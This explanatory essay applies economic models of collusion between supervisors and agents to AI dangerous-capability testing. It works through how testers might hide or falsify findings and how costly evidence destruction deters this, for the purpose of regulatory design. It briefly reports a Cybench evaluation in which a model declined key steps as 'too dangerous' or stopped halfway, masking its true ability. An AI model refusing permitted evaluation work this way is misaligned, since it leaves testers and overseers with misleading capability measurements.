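# Hard evidence in AI testing and the concealment of results by testers

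## When is a test result hard evidence, and who would want it hidden?

In economics, hard evidence is evidence that the recipient can check, so its holder can hide it but cannot make it up. Economists use the idea to study auditors, inspectors and foremen, who report on others to an employer or a government and may have reasons to report falsely. AI testers are in a similar position. Outside bodies test some of the models built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and governments rely on what the testers report. If a tester hides a dangerous ability to protect the company, the government may well be worse off than with no test at all, because it now relies on a report that lists no dangers.

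### The regulator, the tester and the developer

The standard model of this problem comes from the French economist Jean Tirole. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, described an organisation with three tiers. A principal at the top pays for something and wants it done well. An agent at the bottom does the work and knows more about it than anyone else. A supervisor in the middle produces nothing, and his job is to find out about the agent and tell the principal. Tirole's examples run from a government, its defence department and a weapons contractor to a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter. In AI testing the regulator is the principal, the tester is the supervisor and the developer is the agent. (AI researchers also use "agent" for a model that acts on its own through software tools. In the economic models the agent is the company.)

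A regulator that cannot trust its testers could do the testing itself. Tirole expected principals to try this, since they have a strong reason to supervise directly if they can, but regulators often lack the ability to test AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for private auditors partly because the public would otherwise depend entirely on governments for the technical expertise, capacity and agility the work requires. They also doubt that publishing more information would be an adequate substitute, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. The American government's own testing centre is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Under EU law, as set out on the European Commission's *Article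 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the Commission may also appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, an arrangement that matches Tirole's hierarchy.

Having a government tester, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute (AISI), mostly shifts the problem, because ministers and legislators then depend on AISI's reports much as they would on a private firm's. Tirole makes the same point about creating a special corps to check the police, which leaves open the question of who checks the corps.

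### What silence is worth

A developer may want a bad result hidden because it can delay a release, bring restrictions or put off customers. The tester needs a motive too, and Tirole suggests covert transfers, which are benefits that pass from agent to supervisor and that the principal can't act on. They are more commonly called side payments, though most involve no money. Cash leaves a trail that the principal could use as proof of collusion, so Tirole expects favours instead. Defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. Workers reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. An AI developer could offer a tester another contract, early access to the next model, or a job, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

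Tirole gives two reasons why a supervisor (here, the tester) would side with the agent (the developer) rather than the principal (the regulator), even though the principal also hands out rewards. First, the agent usually knows what the supervisor saw, or at least knows his own conduct, so he can tell whether the supervisor kept his side of a bargain. The principal cannot check the supervisor's loyalty in this way. Second, the supervisor and agent often deal with each other for longer than either deals with the principal, which makes unwritten bargains easier to enforce. Both reasons plausibly apply to AI. A developer who runs the model on its own computers can often see the tester's prompts and the model's answers, and regulators' staff change over time.

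None of this shows that any AI tester has hidden a finding. Brundage and colleagues make the more limited complaint that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

### What an AI test produces

An AI evaluation is a set of attempts at tasks, with a record of each attempt and a verdict on it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) works through a typical example using Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. Each exercise hides a short piece of text, called a flag, inside a computer system, and the model passes if it submits the right flag. The team ran all 40 exercises 10 times, for 400 attempts. In each attempt, the model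 could run commands on an isolated Linux machine and use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Every attempt leaves a transcript of the instructions, model replies, commands and results. The log is the wider record, with details such as settings, timestamps and error codes. A grader then decides whether the attempt counts as a success. In Cybench the grader is a simple check for the right flag, but for other tasks it may be a person or a second AI model. The verdicts add up to a score. For example, AISI tested a version of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks on company networks and reported success in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. Finally, the testers write a conclusion about what the score means.

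Each of these steps loses information. In the Cybench case, the scores were lower than the team expected. When the team read some transcripts of low-scoring attempts, they found several in which the model had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A reader with only the scores could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or refused to use it.

Suppose a tester has a model attempt a dangerous task 500 times, such as breaking into a copy of a hospital's network, and the model succeeds 70 times, or 14 percent. The developer would much prefer a report of 10 successes, or 2 percent, which a reader could attribute to luck. Whether the tester can report the lower number depends on what the regulator can check.

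### Hard, forgeable and soft

Later economists took their definition of hard evidence from Tirole's 1986 article, which has nearly the same title as his working paper. In the article, the supervisor either sees the truth about the agent or sees nothing. If he has seen the truth, he can prove it to the principal or claim to have seen nothing. If he has seen nothing, he can only say so. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, writes the supervisor's possible reports as {σ, ∅}, where σ is what he saw and ∅ stands for nothing, and describes such evidence as "verifiable but hideable".

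In the variant that Baliga analyses, which Tirole published in 1992, the supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the agent's costs are low, which the agent would like to hide, but never proof that they are high. Tests of dangerous abilities are similarly one-sided, because one success shows that the model can do the task, while five hundred failures show only that this tester, with these tools, did not get the model to do it.

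Not all evidence is this good, and Cont, in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, sorts it into three grades.

The best test results are hard evidence in Tirole's sense, meaning that a tester can hide them but can't fabricate them. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that makes a model give detailed instructions for a nerve agent nearly every time. A regulator with access to the same model can enter the prompt and check whether it works.

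The next grade is forgeable evidence, which the supervisor can falsify only with the agent's help. Cont takes this grade from Kofman and Lawarree's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), which models shareholders who rely on an auditor's reports about a manager when the two may collude. A log of AI test runs fits this description well. AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, records the identifier that the developer's system assigns to each request, for many developers' models. If a tester made up transcripts alone, the identifiers would match nothing in the developer's records, but a developer who joined in could make the records match. The developer could also secretly supply a weaker version of the model, in which case the transcripts would be accurate but would record tests of the wrong model.

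Soft information is a report that the principal has no way to check. For example, "in our judgment the model gives little real help to a beginner" is soft because a tester can write it after any result.

Forgeable evidence, the middle grade, may be less useful than it looks. In Cont's model, where the supervisor can also make honest mistakes, it is equivalent to soft information for the principal. That makes sense if collusion is the worry, because forging the evidence takes the agent's help, which a colluding supervisor can count on. Forgeable evidence does guard against a tester who cheats alone, for example out of laziness.

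A test result is hard evidence only if others can check it, even when it comes from an experiment. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experiment results as its example of hard information and subjective assessment as its example of soft, but Baliga has a good counterexample from the sociologist Melville Dalton's 1959 study of American factories. A chemical solution in a row of vats was about three times its ideal strength, some ten degrees too warm, and flowing at twice the expected rate. The plant's chemists sampled it every day and recorded that all points met the laboratory ideal. Dalton called their method "graphite analysis" because they did it with a pencil. Their laboratory numbers were soft because nobody above the chemists could check them. For AI tests, checking usually means being able to repeat the work, and NIST, the American standards agency,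 wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for making evaluations reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

### The supervisor who could forge

Much depends on how hard the evidence is, as the two versions of Tirole's paper show. In the January 1985 working paper, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample, counts the faulty parts and reports to the principal, who sees only that the parts arrived. The engineer "can forge evidence" to understate the count.

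This does no harm as long as nobody can make secret deals. The principal pays the engineer a flat wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and sets the worker's pay according to the true number of faults. This arrangement fails if the engineer and worker can make secret deals. If the principal pays less when the engineer reports more faults, the two report few faults and share the gain. If he instead rewards the engineer for reporting faults, the pair profits from faults and the worker has no reason to take care. No scheme based on the report solves this problem, so the supervisor is, in Tirole's words, "completely useless", and the principal does better to hire no engineer.

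He calls the example extreme, and it is, because it assumes that the principal sees nothing else related to quality. If the principal does see something else, the supervisor's pay can be tied to it, and the supervisor becomes worth hiring again. AI regulators eventually get such information by seeing what models do after release, but by then the harm that the test was meant to prevent may have happened.

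The supervisor in the 1986 model can show the truth or say that he has nothing to show, but he cannot produce a false low count. The principal need not treat "nothing to show" as good news and can pay for proof. The supervisor is therefore valuable even when he and the agent can collude. How valuable he is depends on what the developer would pay for silence.

### Hard to invent, hard to destroy

People who call for "hard evidence" from AI tests tend to mean evidence that nobody can invent and that nobody can hide without giving up much. Tirole's hard evidence has only the first property. His supervisor can hide a finding by saying that he found nothing, and he gives up no more than the reward he would have earned by showing it.

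Evidence can be impossible to fake without being impossible to hide, and vice versa. The nerve agent prompt is impossible to fake, but the tester can get rid of it by deleting one line of text. Anyone can write a press release that declares a model safe, but nobody can take it back once thousands of people have copies.

AI test records are easy to destroy by default. Inspect saves its logs in an ordinary folder on the tester's machine unless told otherwise. Deleting the folder takes a second, and there may be no other copy unless someone has arranged for one. Paper files and physical samples take some trouble to get rid of, and a colleague may notice. With digital records, whoever designs the testing system has to make destruction harder or deter it, for example by keeping copies out of the tester's reach or by penalizing gaps in the record.

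### From 70 successes to 10

Cont mentions three ways a supervisor can manipulate information: he can conceal it, distort it, or avoid obtaining it. All three could reduce the 70 successes to about 10.

Concealing results is the simplest method. The tester deletes 60 of the successful transcripts and reports 10 successes in 440 attempts, which is 2.3 percent. The remaining transcripts are all genuine. Tirole describes almost this case in a footnote. An engineer who finds five faulty parts can report two and support the claim with evidence, but may be unable to report more than five, because the worker could challenge him. A count of successes is therefore hard evidence only of a minimum. Ten successful transcripts prove that the model succeeded at least ten times. To trust that it succeeded only ten times, the regulator has to know that there were 500 attempts and see the other 490 transcripts.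 The tester also has a respectable excuse for a gap, since dropping empty and incomplete runs is a normal part of preparing logs for analysis, and Dubois and colleagues did so.

A tester who distorts results keeps all 500 records but changes their contents, for example by switching 60 verdicts from pass to fail. Inspect has a function for editing scores because graders have bugs. The function keeps the old score along with the editor's name and reason, but this history is stored in the same file, and a dishonest tester can write a new file without it. AISI warns its users, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." A regulator who read the transcripts could still notice an attempt that plainly reached its goal but is marked "fail". A careful forger would therefore have to replace the transcripts too, and the developer's help would be useful for that.

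A tester who already has 70 successes on file cannot use the last way, never obtaining the information. But a tester who only suspects what 500 attempts would show can run 50, or give the model a small fraction of the tokens it needs, and then have nothing to hide or falsify. Tirole's main model leaves this out by taking the supervisor's effort as fixed, and he lists the choice of effort among the extensions still to be worked out. Dalton observed, in a passage that Cont quotes, that factory safety and health inspectors usually telephoned before a visit so that they would not see unsafe practices they would feel obliged to report. Cont connects the habit with information that is hard to dispose of once someone has it. A rule that makes test records hard to destroy would likewise give AI testers a reason to avoid obtaining results they would want to hide.

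## How much cheaper is honest reporting when findings are hard to forge and costly to destroy?

To get the truth from a supervisor, a principal has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to him as the agent would pay for his silence. Tirole's *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (1992) works out this amount for a buyer and a supplier, and Baliga restates the model compactly. The model deals with prices and production costs, but most of the reasoning also applies to AI tests.

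### The price of proof

A principal wants one unit of a good, which is worth V to him. The agent can make it at a low cost L or a high cost H, with D = H − L. The agent knows his cost, but the principal knows only that it is H with probability m.

Without a supervisor, the principal has two sensible offers. If he offers L, only a low-cost agent accepts, and the principal goes without the good with probability m. If he offers H, both types accept. Tirole assumes that the good is valuable enough that offering H is better, meaning V − H is greater than (1 − m)(V − L). The principal therefore always pays H, and a low-cost agent makes a profit of D because the principal can't tell that the agent's cost is low.

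The supervisor's job is to find out the agent's cost. If the cost is L, he gets proof of it with probability a, and otherwise he gets nothing. The evidence is hard, so he can hide proof but not invent it. If he shows proof, the principal pays only L and the agent makes no profit. If not, the principal pays H as before.

An agent whom the supervisor has caught loses D if the proof comes out, so he will pay up to D to keep it hidden. Only a fraction k of any bribe reaches the supervisor, because a disguised favour is usually worth less to him than it costs the agent, so the supervisor can get at most kD for staying silent. If the principal offers a smaller reward for proof, the agent can outbid it with a bribe of less than D. A reward of kD is enough to prevent this, because the model assumes that an indifferent supervisor reports the truth.

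*A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives the standard reason why the principal should pay the reward rather than save it and tolerate some bribery. A bribe loses part of its value in the transfer, so the principal could write the same outcome into the official contract and keep the part that would have been lost.

The principal's expected cost has three parts. With probability m the agent's cost is high and the price is H. With probability (1 − m)a the cost is low and the supervisor proves it, so the principal pays L to the agent and kD to the supervisor. In the remaining cases the cost is low but nobody can prove it, and the price is H again. Together:

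expected cost = mH + (1 − m)[a(L + kD) + (1 − a)H]

Without a supervisor the cost is H, so hiring one saves (1 − m)a(1 − k)D. If bribes arrive in full, k is 1 and the saving is zero. The principal still learns the truth, but he pays the supervisor everything he saves on the price.

Suppose that L is 60, H is 100 and the good is worth 200 to the principal. The agent's cost is high half the time (m = 0.5), the supervisor proves a low cost 60 percent of the time (a = 0.6), and 80 percent of a bribe arrives (k = 0.8). D is then 40 and the reward for proof is 32. The principal pays 100 with no supervisor. An honest supervisor, who reports what he finds without any reward, would lower the expected cost to 88. A supervisor who would take bribes lowers it only to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 100), or 97.6. The possibility of collusion removes 9.6 of the 12 that an honest supervisor would save,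 even though no bribe is paid.

The reward is safe to offer because the supervisor cannot forge evidence. If a bare claim were enough to earn 32, a supervisor with no proof would still claim that the cost was low. Baliga points out that the supervisor would sometimes collect, because the agent's cost can be low when the supervisor has found nothing, which happens 20 percent of the time in the example. When the cost was high, the agent would refuse to work for 60, and the principal would lose a good worth 200 that he could have bought for 100. Baliga's main result is that a different contract can reach the same 97.6 with soft information, so in this model hard evidence allows a simpler contract for honest reporting but doesn't make honest reporting cheaper.

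### A cost of destroying the proof

In Tirole's model, a supervisor who hides a finding loses only the reward for reporting it. The extension worked out here, which is in neither Tirole nor Baliga, adds a cost d of making the finding disappear. The agent still pays at most D for silence, and the supervisor still receives kD of it, but his net gain is now only kD − d. The principal can therefore cut the reward to that amount. Once d reaches kD, the supervisor gains nothing by staying silent, and the reward falls to zero.

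| Situation | Reward for proof | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | none | 100 |
| Hard evidence, free to hide | 32 | 97.6 |
| Hard evidence, d = 20 | 12 | 91.6 |
| Hard evidence, d = 32 or more | 0 | 88 |
| Honest supervisor | 0 | 88 |

Each unit of the destruction cost d saves the principal 0.3, because he would have paid the reward in 30 percent of cases. Hard evidence alone achieves a fifth of the saving that an honest supervisor would bring. Adding a destruction cost of 20 raises that share to 70 percent, so most of the benefit in this example comes from making evidence costly to destroy.

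Nobody pays d, the cost of destroying findings, because the supervisor reports them instead. But someone has to build and run the system that makes destruction costly, and in the example that system is worth at most 9.6 per inspection, the difference between 97.6 and 88.

A destruction cost can also decide whether a supervisor is worth hiring. *A Re-examination of Collusion* drops Tirole's assumption that a principal without a supervisor would pay the high price, and finds that fighting collusion can then cost more than it is worth. Suppose the agent's cost is high only 20 percent of the time. Without a supervisor, the principal does best to offer 60 and accept the occasional refusal, for an expected gain of 112. If he hires a supervisor and pays 32 for proof, he gains only 103.8, so he is better off without one. With a destruction cost of 20, the reward drops to 12 and the gain rises to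 113.4. The supervisor becomes worth hiring once the destruction cost passes 17.

The closest published equivalent of d is the supervisor's career, which the same paper adds to the model. Supervisors differ in how good they are at finding proof, and nobody knows in advance who is good. The next principal hires a supervisor who shows proof, because he looks more able, but not one who hides it, because he looks as if he found nothing. The first principal can therefore reduce the reward for proof by the full value of the next job. If a finding raises the supervisor's estimated chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, the next job is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 32, or 11.2, and a reward of 20.8 is enough instead of 32. This works only if the first principal tells the second what the supervisor reported, and if the second wants supervisors who find proof.

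### Who should face the penalty?

The cost of destroying evidence is d = c + pF, where c is the effort of destroying it, p is the chance that someone notices, and F is the penalty if they do. For a folder of test logs on the tester's own machine, c is close to zero, so the deterrent has to come from the expected penalty, pF.

A 10 percent chance of a penalty of 200 gives a d of 20. A regulator could in principle get the same d from a smaller chance and a bigger penalty, but a penalty can't exceed what the supervisor has to lose. If that is 50, a 10 percent chance of detection gives a d of only 5, and the expected cost is 96.1. Raising d to 20 would take a 40 percent chance of detection, and raising it to 32 would take 64 percent. A supervisor with less than 32 to lose would sell his silence even if he were certain to be caught, unless the principal also paid him for proof. What he has to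 lose includes his licence and future work, so the limit is often well above his cash savings.

Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on detection when testers are small. They can raise p by requiring logs that reveal deletions, or through spot checks by someone other than the tester. Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude, and find that the best contract may include random external audits.

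If concealment also exposes the agent to an expected penalty of e, he will pay only D − e for silence, and the reward falls to k(D − e) − d. With d at 20 and e at 10, the reward is 4 and the expected cost is 89.2. Raising e to 15 eliminates the reward. A unit of e lowers the reward slightly less than a unit of d does, because e reduces the bribe the agent pays, and part of that bribe would have been lost before it reached the supervisor. But the agent usually has more money than the supervisor, so e can be set higher.

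A fine for concealment makes honest reporting cheaper, but a fine for what the report reveals makes it more expensive. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Suppose that in the example, proof of a low cost also damages the agent's reputation by 10, on top of lowering the price. With no penalty for concealment, hiding the proof is now worth 50 to him, so the supervisor's reward has to rise to 40 and the expected cost returns to 100. There may still be good reasons to penalize what reports reveal, such as discouraging developers from building dangerous models, but a regulator who does so should expect to need a higher penalty for concealment.

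These results don't apply to a supervisor who never looks for evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's 1986 model to the case where the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore the problem if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise, he has to widen the gap between what he pays for proof and what he pays for an empty report.

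A destruction cost doesn't encourage the supervisor to look for proof, and it can even discourage him if it leads the principal to cut the reward too far. Suppose looking costs the supervisor 3 and he finds proof 30 percent of the time. He then needs a reward of at least 10 to look, even if nobody bribes him. The expected cost can therefore fall to 91 but not to 88, and raising the destruction cost d beyond 22 doesn't reduce it further. If the agent is also willing to pay him not to look, the reward may have to be higher.

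### From suppliers to AI developers

In AI testing, the low-cost agent corresponds to a developer whose model has a dangerous ability, and D to the developer's gain from a clean report. Here a is the probability that the tester gets the model to show the ability, and m is the probability that there is nothing to find. Paying H corresponds to the regulator allowing the model's release without conditions.

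Tirole's model differs from AI testing in several ways, and the first makes hard evidence look more valuable in AI testing. In Tirole's model the principal loses exactly what the agent gains, because both are the same money. Releasing a dangerous AI model might harm the public far more than it benefits the developer. If the harm is 400 and the developer's gain is 40, a reward of 32 for a finding that prevents the harm would produce an expected saving per test of 0.3 × (400 − 32), or about 110, instead of 2.4. The saving would be 108 even if bribes reached the tester in full, the case in which Tirole's supervisor saves the principal nothing.

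D can also be far larger than a tester's total assets. Suppose a delayed release would cost a developer $500 million, and only a tenth of a side payment that large could reach the tester without attracting attention. The tester could then receive up to $50 million for staying silent. A small testing organisation with $20 million to lose would still be $30 million ahead if it were certain to be caught. To remove that gain without offering a reward, the regulator would have to threaten the developer with an expected penalty of $300 million for concealment. These figures are invented, but a regulator that relies on fining testers should do the same calculation with real ones.

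Tirole's k is never more than 1, which makes sense for cash but less sense for access to a model. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and a select few get early or privileged access. They depend on the developers' goodwill for it, and sometimes for funding. Early access may cost a developer little and be worth a lot to a tester whose reputation rests on having it. If a favour is worth 25 percent more to the tester than it costs the developer, k is 1.25, the reward for proof in the original example rises to 50, and the expected cost is 103. The principal would then do better with no supervisor. A destruction cost of 20 would lower the expected cost to 97 and make the supervisor worth hiring again. Brundage and colleagues also report that testers usually work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely see, which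 makes such a favour easy to hide.

The biggest difference may be who pays. Tirole's supervisor works for the principal, who rewards him for bad news about the agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, and the highest is an auditor who has enforceable access rights and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. Most third-party audits of algorithms today fall short of the highest grade because the audited company pays for them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, likewise warn of conflicts of interest when evaluators take money from the developers they evaluate or sell them other services.

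A tester in this position gets no reward for proving that a model is dangerous, and may lose a customer by doing so. Career concerns also discourage honest reporting, since the tester's next employer is another developer, which may prefer testers who find little. Without a reward, honesty depends on either the tester's conscience or a destruction cost of at least kD plus the value of any business that an honest report would drive away.

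A regulator could offer testers a reward, such as a bounty for each dangerous ability they can demonstrate. This would suit hard evidence but would be risky for findings that depend on judgment, because testers would have a reason to exaggerate them. It might also conflict with the usual idea of an independent tester. Dave and colleagues mention that third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, which cover contingent pay among other subjects. A flat ban on pay that depends on results would rule out Tirole's reward as well as the developer's bribe.

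Tirole's model assumes that the agent knows what the supervisor has found, and so knows when to offer a bribe. This is probably too pessimistic for some AI tests. *A Re-examination of Collusion* considers an agent who doesn't know what the supervisor has found, which is similar to the position of a developer that can't see the tester's prompts or the AI model's answers. Such an agent can't bribe selectively, and making an offer may reveal information to the supervisor, so the principal may be able to deter collusion for less. The paper gives this possibility little weight, because a go-between who arranges the deal could in theory restore all the gains from collusion.

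### Can the tester afford to lose?

Tirole's 1986 article uses a somewhat different model, in which the supervisor receives bribes in full, can lose money as well as make it, and signs his contract before he learns anything. If he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average income, collusion costs the principal nothing. If he is extremely risk-averse and cares only about his worst possible income, his information is useless to the principal.

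The supplier example shows how both can be true. With k at 1, the reward for proof has to be 40. The supervisor earns it 30 percent of the time, so on average it is worth 12. A risk-neutral supervisor will pay 12 in advance for the job. On average, this covers the principal's spending on rewards, so his expected cost is 88, the same as with an honest supervisor. An extremely risk-averse supervisor won't pay anything in advance, because he might find nothing and lose the money. The principal then bears the full cost of the reward, and his expected cost is 100, the same as with no supervisor. In between, the supervisor will pay between 0 and 12, and the principal's expected cost rises as the supervisor becomes more cautious.

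The intermediate result in the 1992 model depends on different assumptions. As Baliga notes, the supervisor and agent are mostly risk-neutral, neither can have a negative income, and bribes may lose some of their value when paid. The rule against negative incomes stops the principal from selling the job, and he saves money only because of the loss on bribes.

An AI tester could in principle put up a large deposit and earn it back through bounties for proven dangers. A big accounting firm might agree to such terms. A non-profit with a few dozen staff probably wouldn't, because it could go years without a serious finding. Such a non-profit is closer to the second of Tirole's cases.

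A tester's risk aversion makes rewards expensive, but it also makes penalties for concealment more effective. A 10 percent chance of losing 50 deters a risk-averse tester more than a certain loss of 5, even though the average loss is the same.

### Testing what the developer did

The sums so far concern the agent's cost, which he knows and the principal doesn't. Collusion can be much cheaper to prevent when the evidence is about what the agent did. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studies a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort. If the evidence is hard, the possibility of collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs, whatever kind of penalty the principal can impose on the agent. Kessler concludes that the principal does strictly better by monitoring the agent's actions than by auditing his private information.

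A likely reason is that the principal rarely has to pay for such evidence. In Tirole's model, some agents happen to have low costs, and the principal pays the reward every time the supervisor proves it. Effort, however, is the agent's choice. If the principal promises the supervisor a large enough reward for proof of shirking, the agent works because he knows he can't buy the supervisor's silence. The supervisor then has no shirking to prove, so the principal doesn't pay the reward.

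*A Re-examination of Collusion* describes another case in which honest reports are free. The principal offers the low price unless the supervisor proves that the agent's cost is high. The agent wants this proof to come out, so he has no reason to pay for silence. The AI counterpart would be a rule that keeps a model off the market until a tester proves that it is safe. But failing to elicit an ability rarely proves that a model lacks it. The rule works better when the tester has to prove something narrower, such as that the developer has installed a particular safeguard.

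A finished model's ability to break into a hospital's network is closer to Tirole's cost than to Kessler's effort, because the developer influences it through training but may not have intended it and can't always predict it. The developer's conduct is closer to Kessler's effort. It includes whether the developer ran the tests it promised, restricted access to the model's files or delayed a release when its own policy required it. If Kessler's result carries over, regulators should find it cheaper to get honest reports about conduct than about capabilities. But Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments currently concentrate on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave, with comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. They would like auditors to check companies' claims and to compare companies' practices with their own policies and with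 the law.

But much of the evidence about conduct is paperwork that the developer writes. In a companion paper, *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000), Kessler compares several ways of monitoring effort and finds that collusion adds to the principal's costs only when the supervisor can falsify the evidence. A developer and a friendly auditor could write the minutes of a safety meeting that never took place. To benefit from Kessler's result, a regulator would need records that the two couldn't make up afterwards.

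## What can a regulator do with findings that cannot be proved?

Some of a tester's findings are soft information, meaning that they can't be proved. Tirole wrote in a 1986 article, quoted by Cont, that soft information "becomes useless" if the supervisor and the agent collude. Baliga showed in 1999 that this isn't always true, and other economists have since worked out when a principal can use soft information and what it costs him.

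### Why a reward for bad news fails

In the supplier example, the good is worth 200 and costs the agent either 60 or 100. Paying the supervisor 32 for proof of a low cost keeps the supervisor honest, but the same reward backfires if the supervisor can earn it with an unproved claim.

When the supervisor has seen nothing, the cost is still low in two out of seven cases, so he earns about 9 on average by claiming it is low and nothing by being honest. If he claims a low cost every time, the principal gets the good only half the time and pays 92 for it. The principal's average gain is then 54, compared with 100 without the supervisor.

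A flat wage doesn't solve the problem either, because even a small bribe is then enough to buy the supervisor's silence.

### Two reports instead of one

Baliga's solution relies on the agent knowing what the supervisor saw. The principal asks both of them, at the same time, whether the supervisor saw a low cost. Each answers "low" or "nothing", and the agent then decides whether to make the good. If he makes it, the principal pays as follows:

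| | Agent says "low" | Agent says "nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor says "low" | agent 60, supervisor 32 | neither gets anything |
| Supervisor says "nothing" | neither gets anything | agent 100, supervisor 0 |

Neither the supervisor nor the agent can gain by lying if the other tells the truth, because their answers then differ and the principal pays nobody. A supervisor who has seen nothing can therefore no longer collect 32 by raising a false alarm, unless the agent confirms it.

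The agent won't join the supervisor in falsely saying "low". If he did, his price would fall by 40, and the supervisor would have only 32 to compensate him. Together they would receive 92 instead of 100.

The opposite lie is more tempting. If the supervisor has seen a low cost and both say "nothing", together they receive 100 instead of 92. The agent makes a profit of 40, which he can share, but the supervisor gives up 32. Since only 80 percent of a bribe reaches the supervisor, the agent would have to pay his whole profit to make up for that loss, so no bribe the supervisor would accept makes the agent strictly better off.

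The principal pays 92 when the supervisor has seen a low cost, which happens 30 percent of the time, and 100 otherwise. His expected payment is 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 100 = 97.6, the same as with hard evidence.

Baliga also considers a dishonest principal, who might secretly pay one of the two to contradict the other and so avoid paying either. His remedy is to confiscate a large sum from the principal whenever the answers differ. A regulator that kept the fines from such disputes would have the same temptation.

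### Silence without a bribe

Baliga proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only his own behaviour, but he didn't prove that it is the only one. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) carefully describes his result as showing that "there exists an equilibrium" in which hard and soft information are equivalent.

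Silence by both the supervisor and the agent is also an equilibrium. Suppose the supervisor has seen a low cost, and each expects the other to say "nothing". If the supervisor says "low", the answers differ and he earns zero, the same as if he stays silent. The agent makes 40 if both stay silent and would lose it by speaking up. So both can stay silent without any bribe, and the principal pays 100, as he would without a supervisor. The supervisor would prefer the honest outcome, in which he earns 32, but he can't bring it about alone.

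The agent also has little reason to be honest. A price of 60 only covers his cost, so saying "nothing" never leaves him worse off than saying "low", and sometimes leaves him better off. The principal can improve the agent's incentives by paying 61 when both reports are "low". He then prefers to say "low" if he expects the supervisor to say it too. But if he expects the supervisor to stay silent, he still makes a profit of 40 by saying "nothing" and no profit by saying "low".

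False alarms can persist in the same way. If the agent expects the supervisor to say "low" regardless of what the supervisor has seen, the agent gains nothing by objecting.

A supervisor with hard evidence can break the silence by himself, because he collects his 32 for showing the proof whatever the agent says. Proof is therefore worth more than one would infer from the equal costs, since the principal needs only one person to come forward.

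A principal without proof can sometimes use a bet to similar effect. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) make the pay of a supervisor who contradicts the agent depend on which type the agent turns out to be. They set the amounts so that only a supervisor who saw the signal wants to take the bet, and they use a second bet to guard against false alarms.

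In the supplier example, the principal could pay the supervisor 1 when both he and the agent say "nothing". If only the supervisor says "low", the principal offers the agent 60 and pays the supervisor 3 if the agent accepts, or nothing if the agent refuses. A supervisor who saw a low cost then earns 3 by reporting it, compared with 1 for saying "nothing". If he saw nothing, the agent would accept only two times in seven, so saying "low" would earn him 0.86 on average, less than the 1 he gets for saying "nothing". The reward for matching reports of "low" also has to rise by 1, to 33, which brings the expected cost to 98.6, still less than 100.

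Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that, even with the bet, joint lying can return in their model if the agent's refusal of a side deal changes what the supervisor believes about him. The bet also requires a fact that comes out soon enough to settle it. A supplier reveals his cost by accepting or refusing 60, but a dangerous ability in an AI model may stay hidden until another team finds it or somebody misuses it.

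### When the supervisor can be wrong

Baliga's supervisor either sees the truth or sees nothing, while Cont's can also be mistaken. In Cont's model, an agent is either productive or unproductive and chooses how hard to work. The principal has to pay productive agents extra so that they don't pass themselves off as unproductive. The supervisor sometimes gets no signal about the agent, and when he does get one, it is right with probability α.

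A productive agent earns the most when the supervisor reports that he is unproductive. If supervisors were never wrong, the principal could dismiss such a report about an agent who admits to being productive, but he can't once honest mistakes are possible. If nobody can forge evidence, the supervisor and agent can only hide a signal. If they can forge it together, or don't need any, they can also falsely report that the agent is unproductive, and the principal has to pay the supervisor enough to make both hiding a signal and making a false report unprofitable.

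Cont proves that when the signal is noisy, the principal does strictly better with unforgeable evidence than with forgeable evidence or soft information, which are equivalent in this model. Those two are worth something to him only if bribes lose part of their value on the way and the probability that the signal is right, α, is greater than 1/(2 − k), where k is the share of a bribe that arrives. For a k of 0.8, the signal has to be right more than five times in six. If bribes arrive in full, no noisy signal is good enough. With unforgeable evidence, a supervisor who costs nothing is worth having whenever his signal is better than a coin toss.

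Suppose half the agents are productive, and a productive agent gets 41 percent more out of the same effort. The supervisor gets a signal 60 percent of the time, and k is 0.8. Cont's formulas then give the following gains for the principal, as shares of what an honest supervisor would add:

| How often the signal is right | Unforgeable evidence | Forgeable or soft |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 62% | 62% |
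| 99 percent | 61% | 12% |
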